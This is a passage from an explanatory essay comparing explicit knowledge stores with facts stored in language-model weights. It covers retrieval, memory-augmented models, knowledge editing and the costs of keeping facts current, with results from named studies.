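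Network weights have no such record of reasons. The models that Davidson and colleagues trained on replacement facts kept confirming the old answers as well as the new ones. A truth maintenance system does better because it can trace what depends on a withdrawn fact, but only if a person or program recorded the connection. If an editor types in line 3 as a separate fact, it will remain after line 1 is withdrawn.

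These systems can also work with provisional conclusions. *An Assumption Based TMS*, by Johan de Kleer, gives their general form as "Unless there is evidence to the contrary infer A". When two conclusions conflict, the system traces both back to their underlying assumptions and revises one of those assumptions to make the store consistent again, but the assumption it gives up could be the true one.

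### Errors that these checks can miss

A store can be consistent and still contain false facts. If an editor enters 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday, a lookup will return the same wrong date that DeepSeek-V3 gave. The record satisfies the constraint that each person has one birthday, and a truth maintenance system will keep every conclusion drawn from it. Checking the source may expose the mistake, unless the source has the wrong date too. The guarantees that Darari and colleagues derive from completeness statements also assume that the store contains no false facts.

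A false completeness statement can do more harm than an ordinary gap. If a laureate is missing from a list wrongly marked as complete, the answer is "no" instead of "unknown". The rules can also become outdated. *SQuIREL* (2026), a study of how fully Wikidata describes its subjects, lists outdated constraints among the known signs of poor quality.

Some facts don't fit a store's format. Researchers used a program to extract statements from the English Wikipedia and checked whether DBpedia, a store built from Wikipedia, could represent them. According to Razniewski and colleagues, DBpedia could fully express 29% of the statements and partly express another 29%, but could not express the remaining 42%. Completeness statements written in the store's own terms can't describe those gaps, because they can refer only to kinds of fact the store can represent.

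A program may miss a record that exists. One editor may record that a person's lifestyle is veganism, while another records that a person is a vegan, and a search for one form will miss the other. Duplicate entries cause a similar problem. If a physicist has two entries, a program may check the one that doesn't list a prize. In either case, a program that assumes a closed world will answer "no" even though the store contains the correct answer. Language models can help by translating questions into the store's terms, but a mistranslated question may return nothing, which looks the same as a real gap.

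## Language models trained or run with a knowledge store

An explicit store's guarantees cover only its records. When a language model reads those records and writes the answer, the user also depends on what the model looked up and what it does when the search fails. Developers have combined models with stores in several ways, from pasting documents into a prompt to removing facts from pretraining. Most of these methods make answers more accurate, but there is less evidence that they make a model better at noticing gaps in its knowledge.

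### Adding documents to the question

In retrieval-augmented generation, the model receives the question together with a few passages that resemble it. The network is unchanged, so it can still use the knowledge stored in its weights to fill in what the passages leave out, or to override them.

The search may miss the right passage, the passage may contain an error, or the model may misread it. A less obvious failure occurs when the passages are about the right subject but don't contain the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Sufficient Context*, where they call a context sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.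 The answer doesn't have to be true, so a program can apply the definition without knowing the right answer, but a passage that supports a false answer also counts as sufficient.

The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the passages supplied with a question were sufficient to answer it, and its judgments agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. The passages were insufficient for 55% of the questions in Musique, a dataset in which each question requires two to four linked facts.

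Models declined to answer less often when given passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate of declining fell from 100% to 19%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 84% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34% to 31%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the passages answered many of the questions. But when the passages were insufficient, the models tended to give a wrong answer rather than decline. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context may raise a model's confidence.

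Blocking every answer given with insufficient context would discard many correct ones, because leading models still answered 35 to 62% of those questions correctly. In one example, the passages listed a film's actresses, and the model had to supply from its weights which role one of them had played in a television series. The store and the weights each held part of the answer, so checking only one of them would not have shown that the system could answer.

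The researchers therefore trained a small statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the language model's confidence in its own answer. Withholding the answers most likely to be wrong raised the share of correct answers among the rest by 2 to 10%, compared with using confidence alone. For one language model on Musique, adding the sufficiency label gave no improvement. This system therefore detects gaps partly by checking the documents and partly by using the same learned confidence that a model has without them. Fine-tuning models on examples with the answer "I don't know" worked less well, and the fine-tuned models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

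These models date from 2024, but newer systems can have a similar problem. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes a question whose answer nobody knows. Without search, the model recognised this and declined to answer, but with a search tool it ran needless searches and risked a wrong answer. Noisy or irrelevant results can therefore weaken a model's existing ability to recognise and decline such questions.

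### What web search improved

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with web search correctly answered 95% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, and introduces a harder test. The new test has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model asks two follow-up questions after each one, and the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. A judging program then finds the source, reads its full text where possible and checks whether it supports the claim.

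The figures below are the share of checked claims that failed, except in programming, where they are the share of replies with an invented package, import or function. They therefore can't be compared with hallucination rates that leave out correct answers.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
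| The same with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| The same with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |

Search helped most with research and medicine. It made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on law and Opus slightly worse on programming. The rates without search partly reflect the test's rules, because a true claim failed if its citation was wrong, and a model without search has to cite from memory. Developers have since replaced both models.

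Fan and colleagues also separated citations with nonexistent sources or wrong details from citations to real sources that don't support the claim. On research questions, search cut the first kind from 39% to 7% of claims for Opus and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. The second kind fell from 84% to 30% for Opus but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2. One reason the second kind persisted is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model may then identify a paper and its topic but fill in the details without having read it.

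A real citation still makes verification easier. The judging program agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about content, while two annotators agreed with each other on 93%. But the models had the search tool when they wrote the unsupported claims, so access to sources did not ensure that they checked what they wrote.

### Moving facts into a database during training

Retrieval-augmented generation leaves a model's memory intact. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to keep specific facts out of the weights from the start. They later changed "large" to "limited", which describes the idea better. Their method has three stages:

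1. **Extract the facts.** GPT-4o marked facts in 1,000 documents. The team used these examples to train a smaller model, which marked the rest of a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. Each fact became a database entry with a subject, a relation and a value, such as "Napoleon, place of birth, Ajaccio". The database had 54.6 million entries.
2. **Train without rewarding recall.** The training text contains a lookup before each marked fact. For Napoleon, the model sees the request for his place of birth, then the value "Ajaccio", and then the original sentence. Training ignores the model's prediction of the returned value.
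3. **Interleave writing with lookups.** In use, the model writes until it produces a marker that starts a lookup. It writes the subject and relation, and software finds the most similar entry, provided the similarity is at least 0.6. The software inserts the value, and the model continues.

The training loss is

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where the sum covers every token *x*ₜ except those in the returned values. The model still learns to write "Ajaccio" in the sentence itself, but by then the value is in front of it, so it only has to copy. It does learn to produce the lookup request, because those tokens remain in the sum.

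The team compared these models with ordinary models of the same size and design, trained on the same text. In one test, the models wrote biographies, and the team measured the share of statements that a trusted source supported. In the other, the models had to complete factual statements such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian …" with the right word.

| Design and number of weights | Biographies, ordinary | Biographies, with database | Statements, ordinary | Statements, with database |
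|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | 11% | 21% | 41% | 55% |
| Llama 2, 176 million | 10% | 31% | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 14% | 24% | 45% | 59% |
| Llama 2, 382 million | 14% | 32% | 52% | 58% |

The database at least doubled the accuracy of the Llama 2 models' biographies and improved every other score. The standard Llama 2 model, with 7 billion weights, scored 34% and 61%, only slightly more than the 382-million-weight model with a database. This comparison somewhat favours the small model, because it trained only on Wikipedia and the tests suit Wikipedia knowledge. The gain on statements also depends on the scoring. A statement counted as right if the answer appeared among the first five words, but when only the first token counted, the largest model improved by 0.1 points.

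With the database switched off, the 382-million-weight model scored 13% on biographies and 39% on statements, below the ordinary model on both. Much of its factual ability had therefore moved to the database. It still scored 39% on statements because some facts stayed in the weights, or because the wording of a statement often reveals the answer.

### Deleting a fact

Removing a fact from an ordinary model requires further training, which can damage its other knowledge, whereas removing one from a database only requires deleting its entry. Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on TOFU, a collection of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. They deleted the entries for 5% of the authors' data and compared the model's behaviour with that of a model that had never learned that data.

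A statistical test found no significant difference between the two, and performance on other subjects did not fall. NPO, a leading method that edits the weights instead, made the model worse at other tasks and caused it to forget related information. A statistical test can miss a small difference, so the result doesn't prove that every trace was gone. Invented authors are also an easy case. Facts about Napoleon may appear under several subjects and relations, so an editor would have to find every entry that reveals the deleted fact.

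After facts about an author are deleted, a model that behaves as if it had never learned them can still invent a birthplace instead of reporting a gap. In the successor system, Co-LMLM, software rejects a search result when its similarity to the request is below 0.7, and the model then continues writing from its weights. Feldman and colleagues chose this so that the model could still answer questions the store doesn't cover. But the user isn't told that the search failed, and what follows may be a guess.

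### A small model that outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5

Unlike the earlier design, Co-LMLM allows any short piece of text as a fact and doesn't require the model to write its request in words. Instead, software uses the network's internal activity at the lookup marker as the search vector.

To make this work, Feldman and colleagues paired every marked fact with a question, such as "Where was Napoleon born?". Training made the vector at the fact's position, *f*, resemble the vector for its own question, *q*, more than the vectors for other questions in the same batch. Half of this extra loss is the average over facts of

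−log [exp(*f*·*q* / 0.07) / Σ exp(*f*·*q*′ / 0.07)],

where *f*·*q* measures similarity and the sum covers all the questions *q*′ in the batch. The other half matches questions to facts in the same way. If *f* has a similarity of 0.8 to the right question and 0.6 to the only other one, the fraction is about 0.95 and the loss is small. If the two similarities are equal, the fraction is 0.5 and training pushes the vectors apart.

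The largest version of Co-LMLM, with 360 million weights, scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 obscure factual questions. That put it above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard, but Claude answered without lookups, while Co-LMLM could consult about 240 million pieces of text from Wikipedia. The test's makers designed it to measure knowledge stored in a model's weights. With lookups disabled, Co-LMLM scored 0.5%.

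A fairer comparison is with an ordinary model of the same size and training data that receives four Wikipedia passages with each question:

| Correct answers | General trivia | Obscure subjects | SimpleQA Verified | Completing statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 19% | 19% | 1% | 51% |
| Ordinary model with passages | 43% | 34% | 15% | 86% |
| Co-LMLM | 37% | 51% | 22% | 55% |
| Co-LMLM without lookups | 9% | 17% | 1% | 33% |
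| Co-LMLM with a forced lookup | 43% | 53% | 28% | 59% |
| Co-LMLM with passages | 49% | 52% | 28% | 87% |

Co-LMLM did better than a model given retrieved passages on obscure subjects and SimpleQA Verified, and worse on the other two tests. It also kept its general language ability, averaging 55.1% on five common-sense and science tests, compared with 55.0% for the ordinary model. A good store can therefore make a small model much more useful, and training the model to use one can work better than adding passages afterwards. These scores count only right answers and don't distinguish a model that declines from one that invents an answer, so they don't show that the small model is better than Claude at judging what it knows.

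### Training on text without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) suppressed recall differently, using a program to replace the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with numbered placeholders before pretraining. "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio" becomes something like "PERSON1 was born in PLACE1". A name keeps the same placeholder throughout a document but gets a new one in other documents, so the network can follow the sentence without connecting facts about Napoleon from different texts. The program left dates and numbers in place and missed about 13% of names.

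When the model is used, the same program hides the names in the question and any documents, then puts them back in the answer. The researchers trained models with 135 million to 3 billion weights and compared each with an ordinary model trained on the original text. They also fine-tuned both models on every task. The results below are for a model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 10 billion tokens. Natural Questions is the set of real Google queries that earlier experiments also used.

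| Measure | Ordinary model | Trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Facts completed without documents | 27% | 2% |
| Natural Questions, right with retrieved passages | 36% | 45% |
| Natural Questions, declined with retrieved passages | 11% | 19% |
| Natural Questions, unsupported answers with a search tool | 22% | 13% |
| Calibration error on questions with a context | 0.115 | 0.083 |

The fall in recall is partly a result of the method, because the program can restore only names that appeared in the input. Without documents, the model usually can't output the right name, even if its weights contain it. With documents, it declined more often than the ordinary model but gave more right answers too. It was also better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing. When the search had failed to find the passage with the answer,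 its score was 63, compared with 54 for the ordinary model.

This is the best evidence here that changing how a model uses knowledge can improve coverage awareness as well as accuracy. However, the model's awareness is of the evidence it is given, not of what its weights contain. The known-name features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 could hardly form in a network that almost never sees a name. Removing names also removes the cue that leads an ordinary model to answer confidently about someone familiar, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did about Karpathy's papers. It is uncertain whether the advantage would hold in large models, since the models tested were small and trained on at most 20 billion tokens.

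### Memories that people can't read

Memory layers and similar tables of learned vectors, such as DeepSeek's recent Engram, keep the added facts inside the network. In *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify Engram as a table of hashed lookup slots that stays fixed after training. A hash is a formula that turns a piece of text into a slot number, so the network can go straight to the vector in that slot.

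*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes two versions of Engram, trained on 262 billion tokens. The larger one has 39.5 billion weights, 18.5 billion of them in the lookup table, but it needs no more computation per token than the smaller one, which has 27 billion. The design adds capacity efficiently, but like other learned memories, the table holds nothing a person could read or check. Gao and colleagues don't count such memories as explicit knowledge even when developers build them from database entries. The lookup also can't reveal a gap by returning an empty result, because a hash produces a slot number for any text, including a name the model has never seen.

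In *ExplicitLM*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a language model with a memory bank of a million entries, each a sequence of up to 16 tokens that software can turn back into words. The team filled a fifth of the entries with facts they selected and froze, and training can change the rest. The model did up to 44% better than an ordinary one on tasks that require knowledge, and it found relevant entries more often when its answers were right.

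People can read the entries in this memory, but that alone doesn't enable the model to detect gaps in it. The search selects the most similar of its candidates, even when the match is poor. The test questions covered the kind of facts that the memory contained, so the results show that the model could use its memory, but not whether it would detect that a fact was missing.

### Deciding when to look something up

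A system can avoid this decision by searching for every question, as basic retrieval-augmented generation does, but that adds running costs and can turn correct answers into wrong ones. On the 1,399 questions about obscure subjects, forcing Co-LMLM to do a lookup before answering corrected 101 answers and made 63 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 2.7 percentage points. A model that correctly predicted which questions would benefit, and did lookups only for those, would have gained 7.2 points.

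Co-LMLM normally decides for itself when to look up a fact, but it doesn't have to detect its own gaps to do so. It learned where specific facts tend to occur from text in which they were marked, whether or not the network had already memorized them. It should therefore look up the capital of France as readily as the birthplace of an obscure painter. It has learned what kinds of statement need a source, which is probably easier than learning which facts it has retained. Karpathy wanted a small core that looks facts up and knows that it doesn't know them. Co-LMLM looks facts up, but it isn't clear that it recognizes which ones it doesn't know.

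Even this simpler skill is imperfect. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of Co-LMLM's answers about obscure subjects and found 45 errors. In 12 cases, the model never looked up the needed fact. For example, when asked who wrote the screenplay for the film *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the year, the genre and the director, but not the screenwriter. Forcing a lookup found the right answer in half of these 12 cases, including this one. In another 32 cases, the model searched at the right point but retrieved the wrong text. In the remaining case, it had the answer but didn't use it.

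The models trained without names also had to decide when to search. Cohen and colleagues found that they searched for 56% of Natural Questions, compared with 41% for ordinary models, but a model that can recall almost nothing should search nearly every time. The figures are also hard to reconcile. If the model could answer hardly any questions without searching, its overall score of 45% means that about 80% of its searches led to a right answer. Yet it also scored only 45% when it was given passages for every question. It must have picked out almost exactly the questions that a search could answer, written much better search requests, or answered more questions without help than its closed-book scores suggest. Only the first would be strong evidence of coverage awareness, and testing it would require separate scores for the questions it searched for and those it didn't.

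An ordinary model with an optional search tool depends much more on a sense of its own gaps, because it has to judge whether its memory is good enough. Fan and colleagues found that this sense fails where a search would be most useful. They asked models without search about invented artworks and papers, and about real but little-known ones, with 50 questions in each group. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to guess about the real ones. The researchers suggest that the training text contains enough about an obscure item to encourage a guess, but not enough to make the guess correct. The contrast doesn't hold for all invented names, since the models that Dasu and colleagues tested often treated nonexistent software packages as real.

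A lookup can also return a correct record that answers the wrong question. When asked who wrote *Rage*, Co-LMLM found Bob Woodward, who did write a book with that title, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. At least five books are called *Rage*. The search result wasn't missing anything, so the model would have had to detect the ambiguity in the question and prompt the user to specify which book they meant.

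## What it costs to keep knowledge current

A system that looks facts up does a little extra work for every question. A network that has memorised them skips the lookup, but its developers have to alter the weights whenever a fact changes. Which approach takes less work overall depends mainly on how many questions people ask for each fact that changes.

### A cost formula

Either approach has four costs: building it, updating facts that have changed, checking those updates and answering questions. Over *T* years, the total is

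*C* = *B* + *T* × [*F*(*u* + *k*) + *Qa*],

where *B* is the cost of building, *F* is the number of facts that change each year, *u* is the cost of updating one of them, *k* is the cost of checking that update, *Q* is the number of questions each year and *a* is the cost of answering one.

The figures below are invented. They describe a company that already has a language model and wants it to answer questions about the company's products.

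| Invented costs | Store | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Updating one changed fact | $0.50 | $2 |
| Checking one update | $0.50 | $3 |
| Answering one question | $0.002 | $0.001 |

Suppose 20,000 facts change each year and customers ask 10 million questions a year. Over three years, the store costs 50,000 + 3 × (20,000 + 20,000) = $170,000, and the weights cost 20,000 + 3 × (100,000 + 10,000) = $350,000. The store costs more to build, but its lower running costs make up the difference in about five months. The weights would be cheaper over three years if customers asked more than 70 million questions a year, or if fewer than 5,000 facts changed a year.

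Leaving aside building costs, updating a fact costs $4 more in the weights than in a knowledge store, but each answer costs $0.001 less. The weights are therefore cheaper once people ask more than 4,000 questions for every change. On these numbers, a company should look up facts that change often, such as its prices, but can leave stable facts, such as the capital of France, in the weights.

A round of retraining costs about the same whether ten facts have changed or ten thousand, so if developers retrain *r* times a year at a cost of *R* per round, *rR* replaces *Fu* in the formula. Retraining less often saves money but leaves facts out of date for longer. With evenly spaced rounds, a changed fact stays out of date for 1/(2*r*) years on average, or about two weeks if the developers retrain monthly. The formula gives a fair comparison only if both systems answer equally well. Otherwise, the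 cost of any extra errors has to be added.

### The price of a statement

*How much is a triple?* (Paulheim, 2018) estimated that creating a statement costs $2 to $6 in a hand-built knowledge base and 1 to 15 cents in an automatically extracted one. Keeping statements correct costs extra.

Cyc is among the more expensive knowledge stores. Doug Lenat started it in 1984. Lecture slides in the University of Mannheim's *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025) put the first estimate at 350 person-years of work and 250,000 rules. They put the total by 2017 at about 1,000 person-years, $120 million and 21 million axioms and rules, or $5.71 per axiom or rule. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) gives later totals of $200 million and 30 million assertions, or $6.67 per assertion.

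Liu puts the labour at 2,000 person-years, as do Lenat and Marcus. This is hard to reconcile with the slides, since a team of 50 would have added only about 300 person-years between 2017 and 2023. By either count, the work took several times as long as first estimated.

Building Cyc took a long time partly because staff checked by hand whether each axiom was usually true, how far it could be generalised and in which contexts it applied. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, found that larger teams generally produced less in total because their work was less coherent and their reporting chains were longer.

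The price per statement makes Cyc look worse than it is, because one general rule can replace millions of separate statements, as its rule about species does. Most of Cyc's content, such as the fact that horses have heads, also rarely changes and so needs little upkeep. Cyc looks up most specific facts in databases or on the internet. Its history therefore shows the cost of building a store of common sense by hand, but not the cost of keeping a list of company headquarters current. Liu judges the project a failure because Cyc never began to learn for itself, as Lenat had predicted it would, which is a separate question from whether its records were worth their price.

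### Upkeep in Wikidata

Wikidata has far more changing facts than Cyc, and volunteers do much of the work. *WiDiff* (Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2026) counts 2.3 billion revisions of 121 million items in Wikidata's full edit history up to June 2025. Wikidata receives 300 to 1,100 edits a minute, or at least about 158 million a year. Automated accounts make most of the edits, according to Farda-Sarbas (2024). The Civic Tech Guide lists 25,203 recent contributors in May 2025, or about one for every 4,700 items.

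Updates are spread very unevenly across items. Cortés and colleagues left out scholarly articles, astronomical objects and items with fewer than ten changes, and found that the remaining 31 million items averaged 24 revisions each. Of the 45 million scholarly articles, 56% had never been updated.

Most of this work fills in or corrects older facts rather than recording changes in the world. *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?* (Shrinivasan and Razniewski, 2022) examined 200 changes that editors made in 2020 to records of Premier League footballers. Only 9% reflected something that had just happened, such as a transfer. Another 62% filled in older facts, and 29% were corrections. Even among changes to players' teams, only 17% followed a real event. The sample is small and covers one profession, but it suggests that the number of edits greatly overstates *F*.

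Some records are still late. Apple researchers Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues (2025) found in *ODKE+* that facts appear in Wikipedia an average of 69 days before they appear in Wikidata. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study of how many obscure facts language models have memorised, checked the Wikidata records behind its questions against the web. The pass rates in about 120 comparisons were around 95% for founding years but 25% for company headquarters. Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, for example, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019.

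The percentages apply only to little-known subjects, and they are rough because so few checks were spread over ten or more kinds of fact. The difference still makes sense, because a founding year can't go out of date. Other errors had nothing to do with time. About 30% of the sculptures checked had the wrong creator, often because the record named the foundry that cast the bronze.

Updating a knowledge store also doesn't help an application that uses an old copy. Shrinivasan and Razniewski asked QAnswer, a question-answering system, who was president of the United States on 11 March 2021. It answered Donald Trump, who had left office seven weeks earlier.

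Curators can save effort by checking the facts most likely to change. Shrinivasan and Razniewski trained a program to predict whether a property of a subject would change within three years. On a test where half the cases were changes, it scored up to 83% on a measure that accounts for both missed changes and false alarms. A store's managers could use such predictions to decide how often to review each kind of fact, such as checking headquarters every few months but rarely checking birthplaces.

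### How far language models have cut the cost

Apple's system, ODKE+, automates most of the work of keeping the company's knowledge graph current. When someone edits a Wikipedia page, the system fetches the new text and gives a language model a list of the kinds of fact that apply to the subject. The model extracts facts of those kinds, and a second model checks whether the text supports each one. Another program then compares the candidate facts, puts dates and units into a standard form and chooses the most reliable values.

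By September 2025, the system had extracted 19 million facts. Khorshidi and colleagues report that 91% of the language model's raw output was correct, rising to 98.8% after the final ranking. A set of 19 million facts would include about 1.7 million errors at 91% accuracy and about 230,000 at 98.8%. The system adds 150,000 to 250,000 facts a day for its most important subjects, most of them within two hours.

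People still check a small part of the result. A team at Apple reviews about 2,000 statements a week, less than 0.2% of the number added. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how people build and maintain knowledge bases, describes such sampling as the usual way to measure quality. Sampling can show that the error rate has risen, but it leaves nearly all the individual errors in place.

*Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) reports spending about $200 to extract facts from 1,000 papers with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 20 cents a paper. *BizSage* (2026) describes a business research system whose graph cost about $7,300 to build from publications going back to the 1920s. Updating the graph requires processing only the papers added since the last build.

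The cheapest statements come straight from a model's memory. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes 100 million statements collected from GPT-4.1. Researchers asked the model for facts about one person, then about the subjects mentioned in its answers, and so on for ten rounds. This took 18 days and cost $14,136, or about 0.014 cents per statement, roughly 1/70 of Paulheim's lowest figure. But 19.5% of the statements tested were false, and another 5% were only plausible. At a hypothetical and optimistic 10 cents per check, having people check every statement would cost $10 million, about 700 times as much as producing them.

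Automatic checking is cheaper, but its cost depends on how thorough it is. In the climate project, it added only about 1% to the cost of extraction. One program tested whether each statement had a permitted form, another searched the paper for the passage the model had quoted, and a smaller model briefly judged whatever remained. In *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026), a system with several reviewing agents used 80,207 tokens per document, compared with 29,405 for simple extraction.

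Choosing a cheaper model can also be a mistake. *BizSage* compared three models on 50 human-annotated sections. Qwen3 with 8 billion weights gave unstable results, and its errors multiplied when the program merged entries. GPT-5.5 scored 5 to 6 points higher than GPT-4o at identifying entities and supported relations, but *BizSage* kept GPT-4o because the improvement did not justify the cost for the whole collection.

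Language models have therefore greatly reduced *B* and *u* for stores, but *k* has fallen less where a person still has to decide what is true. The stores of 2026 with low *B* and *u* also depend on trained networks to read the documents.

### Retraining and editing a network

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives a rare public price for training a large model. It puts the final training run at about 2.8 million hours of chip time, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens accounted for $5.3 million of this, or roughly $360 per billion tokens. At that rate, training the model on another 10 billion tokens of recent text would cost about $3,600 in computing.

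The side effects are the larger problem. New training can make a model forget facts it learned earlier, as it did in Davidson and colleagues' experiments. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing older text into the new training data, but they have to pay to train on that text too. They may also have to repeat post-training and test the whole model again, since updating one fact can affect any other.

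Storing more facts in weights also raises other costs. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, accuracy across 93 open models rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of weights. A larger model costs more to train and usually more to run, so better coverage raises both *B* and *a*. Hron and colleagues likewise needed unusually large models to make errors rare on a knowledge graph used in their training.

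Knowledge editing is meant to avoid retraining by changing a single fact directly. ROME, a well-known method from 2022, treats one layer of the network as a table that links a subject to its properties. It makes a small change to that layer's weights so that the subject leads to the new property while other entries change as little as possible. A later method, MEMIT, spreads thousands of such edits over several layers.

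An edited model may repeat a new fact but still get wrong what follows from it. If a developer edits a model to name Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, its answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. Zhong, Wu and colleagues tested such questions in *MQuAKE* (2023) and found that edited models recalled the new facts well but failed badly on questions that combined them with other facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), which used about 5,000 edits, found similar failures. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than the editing methods.

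Both studies used old models. A reasoning model might do better, because it can write down the new prime minister's name before looking for the spouse. A database follows the same two links every time, so correcting one record changes both answers, unless someone has stored the previous prime minister's spouse as a separate fact.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Storing facts in a model's weights can reduce the computation needed for each answer. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Engram Injection*, whose method is separate from DeepSeek's Engram table. They left a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on dated facts about invented people. The model received the current time as a numerical signal.

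With 140 facts in the prompt, the model processed 2,442 tokens for each question, which took 0.362 seconds. With the facts in the adapter, it processed 6 tokens in 0.042 seconds. These times cover only processing the prompt, not generating the answer or writing the facts into the weights.

Training one version of the adapter took an average of 1,690 seconds. If each question saves 0.32 seconds, the adapter must answer about 5,300 questions to make up for its training time. This figure is rough because the training time and reading times come from different versions. If a fact changes before then and the developers have to retrain the adapter, they don't recover the time.

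Few systems, however, would put every fact in every prompt. When Siavoshian and colleagues retrieved only the four most relevant records, the prompt shrank to about 144 tokens. In another set of measurements, complete answers took 0.154 seconds with retrieval, 0.326 seconds with all the facts in the prompt and 0.912 seconds with the adapter. Because those runs used different software and the retrieval vectors were prepared in advance, they don't prove that the adapter is slower, but they show that a shorter prompt doesn't guarantee a faster answer.

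The adapter also failed the test that matters most for changing facts. The researchers asked it about 62 facts that had changed, once for a date before the change and once for a date after it. Each relevant fact was seven days old, an age they had kept out of training. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

| Method | Average prompt, in tokens | Pairs answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
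| All earlier records in the prompt | 1,734 | 59 of 62 |
| Four retrieved records | 144 | 62 of 62 |
| Facts in an adapter, either version | 5 | 0 of 62 |

For times used in training, the same kind of adapter had recalled over 97% of facts. It had stored the values but did not reliably return the one that applied on a given date. The adapter saved reading time but gave no usable answers on this test. The test covered only one small model, invented facts and a single age, so it doesn't show that weights can never hold dated facts.

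Writing facts into the adapter affected other knowledge. When the researchers used it to replace facts the model already knew, 96 to 100% of the edits succeeded, but a measure of how well other facts survived fell from 0.87 to 0.80. The adapter also made the model worse at recognizing gaps in its knowledge. Asked about eight personal details that nobody had supplied, the model with the adapter invented seven, while the original model was asked about four and invented none. Adding examples of abstention to a fifth of the training data reduced the inventions to zero and slightly improved recall.

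### Costs that are harder to price

When an answer is wrong, someone has to find out why, and a program can do part of this if the store records dates. *ChurnBench* (2026) defines a freshness error as an answer that is wrong now but was right when the system last fetched the facts it used, and a reasoning error as one that was right at neither time. Telling them apart saves effort, because freshness errors call for more frequent updates and reasoning errors call for a better model. A developer who finds a wrong date in a network's answer usually can't tell whether the training text was wrong, the fact was never learned, or later training disturbed it.

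Keeping the history that makes this possible takes storage space. Cortés and colleagues' record of changes to Wikidata takes up 4.43 terabytes. The record also depends on editors to explain their changes, and they give a reason only 35% of the time when they mark a statement as deprecated.

Deleting information on request is simpler in a store, but it can conflict with keeping a history. *StaleBench* (2026) warns that overwriting an old fact destroys a record that auditors may need, and that a mistaken merge can't be undone. Marking the old fact as invalid avoids both problems but takes more storage. It also wouldn't satisfy someone who wants the information deleted, so a store needs to support both invalidation and deletion.

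Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, rate memory in weights as the weakest kind for auditing and deletion. Siavoshian and colleagues partly addressed this by storing each fact in its own removable unit. Removing the units for one group of facts cut recall of them from 98% to 1%, while recall of the others stayed at 97%. The team cautions that this doesn't prove the information is unrecoverable. Separate units make a network more like a knowledge store, but people can't read the entries, and each fact takes up about 220 kilobytes, compared with perhaps 100 bytes for a short sentence.

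People also have to decide what a knowledge store should contain. Lenat and Marcus describe how Cyc's staff chose which knowledge was worth writing by hand. The staff read random pieces of text and looked for what the writer had assumed readers already knew. For example, readers of "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" know that the wet head belongs to the horse. Staff would record that horses have heads and barns don't, then look for the most general version that was still usually true.

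In Wikidata, the choice has become a dispute about capacity. Records of scholarly articles make up about a third of its items. In January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation finished moving them from the main query service to a separate one because the old software could not handle the whole collection. *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026) reports that Wikidata had turned away contributors and large uploads for ten years for lack of capacity. Bluerasberry helps develop a tool that depends on the article records, and wants the collections reunited when the Foundation moves to new software, which it plans to do in 2027. But Bluerasberry believes the organisations running Wikidata doubt whether it should hold citation data at all.

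Developers of language models choose training text rather than individual facts, so what a network retains depends largely on what people write about. For well-known subjects, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that models got names right 73% of the time but founding or opening years only 47%. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. The editors of a knowledge store can require an opening year for every bridge, but they then have to pay for the work of finding each one.

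## Experiments that could decide the question

The choice between a network and a store also depends on how reliably each declines to answer when it lacks a fact. Published benchmarks can't settle this because they compare finished products that differ in too many ways.

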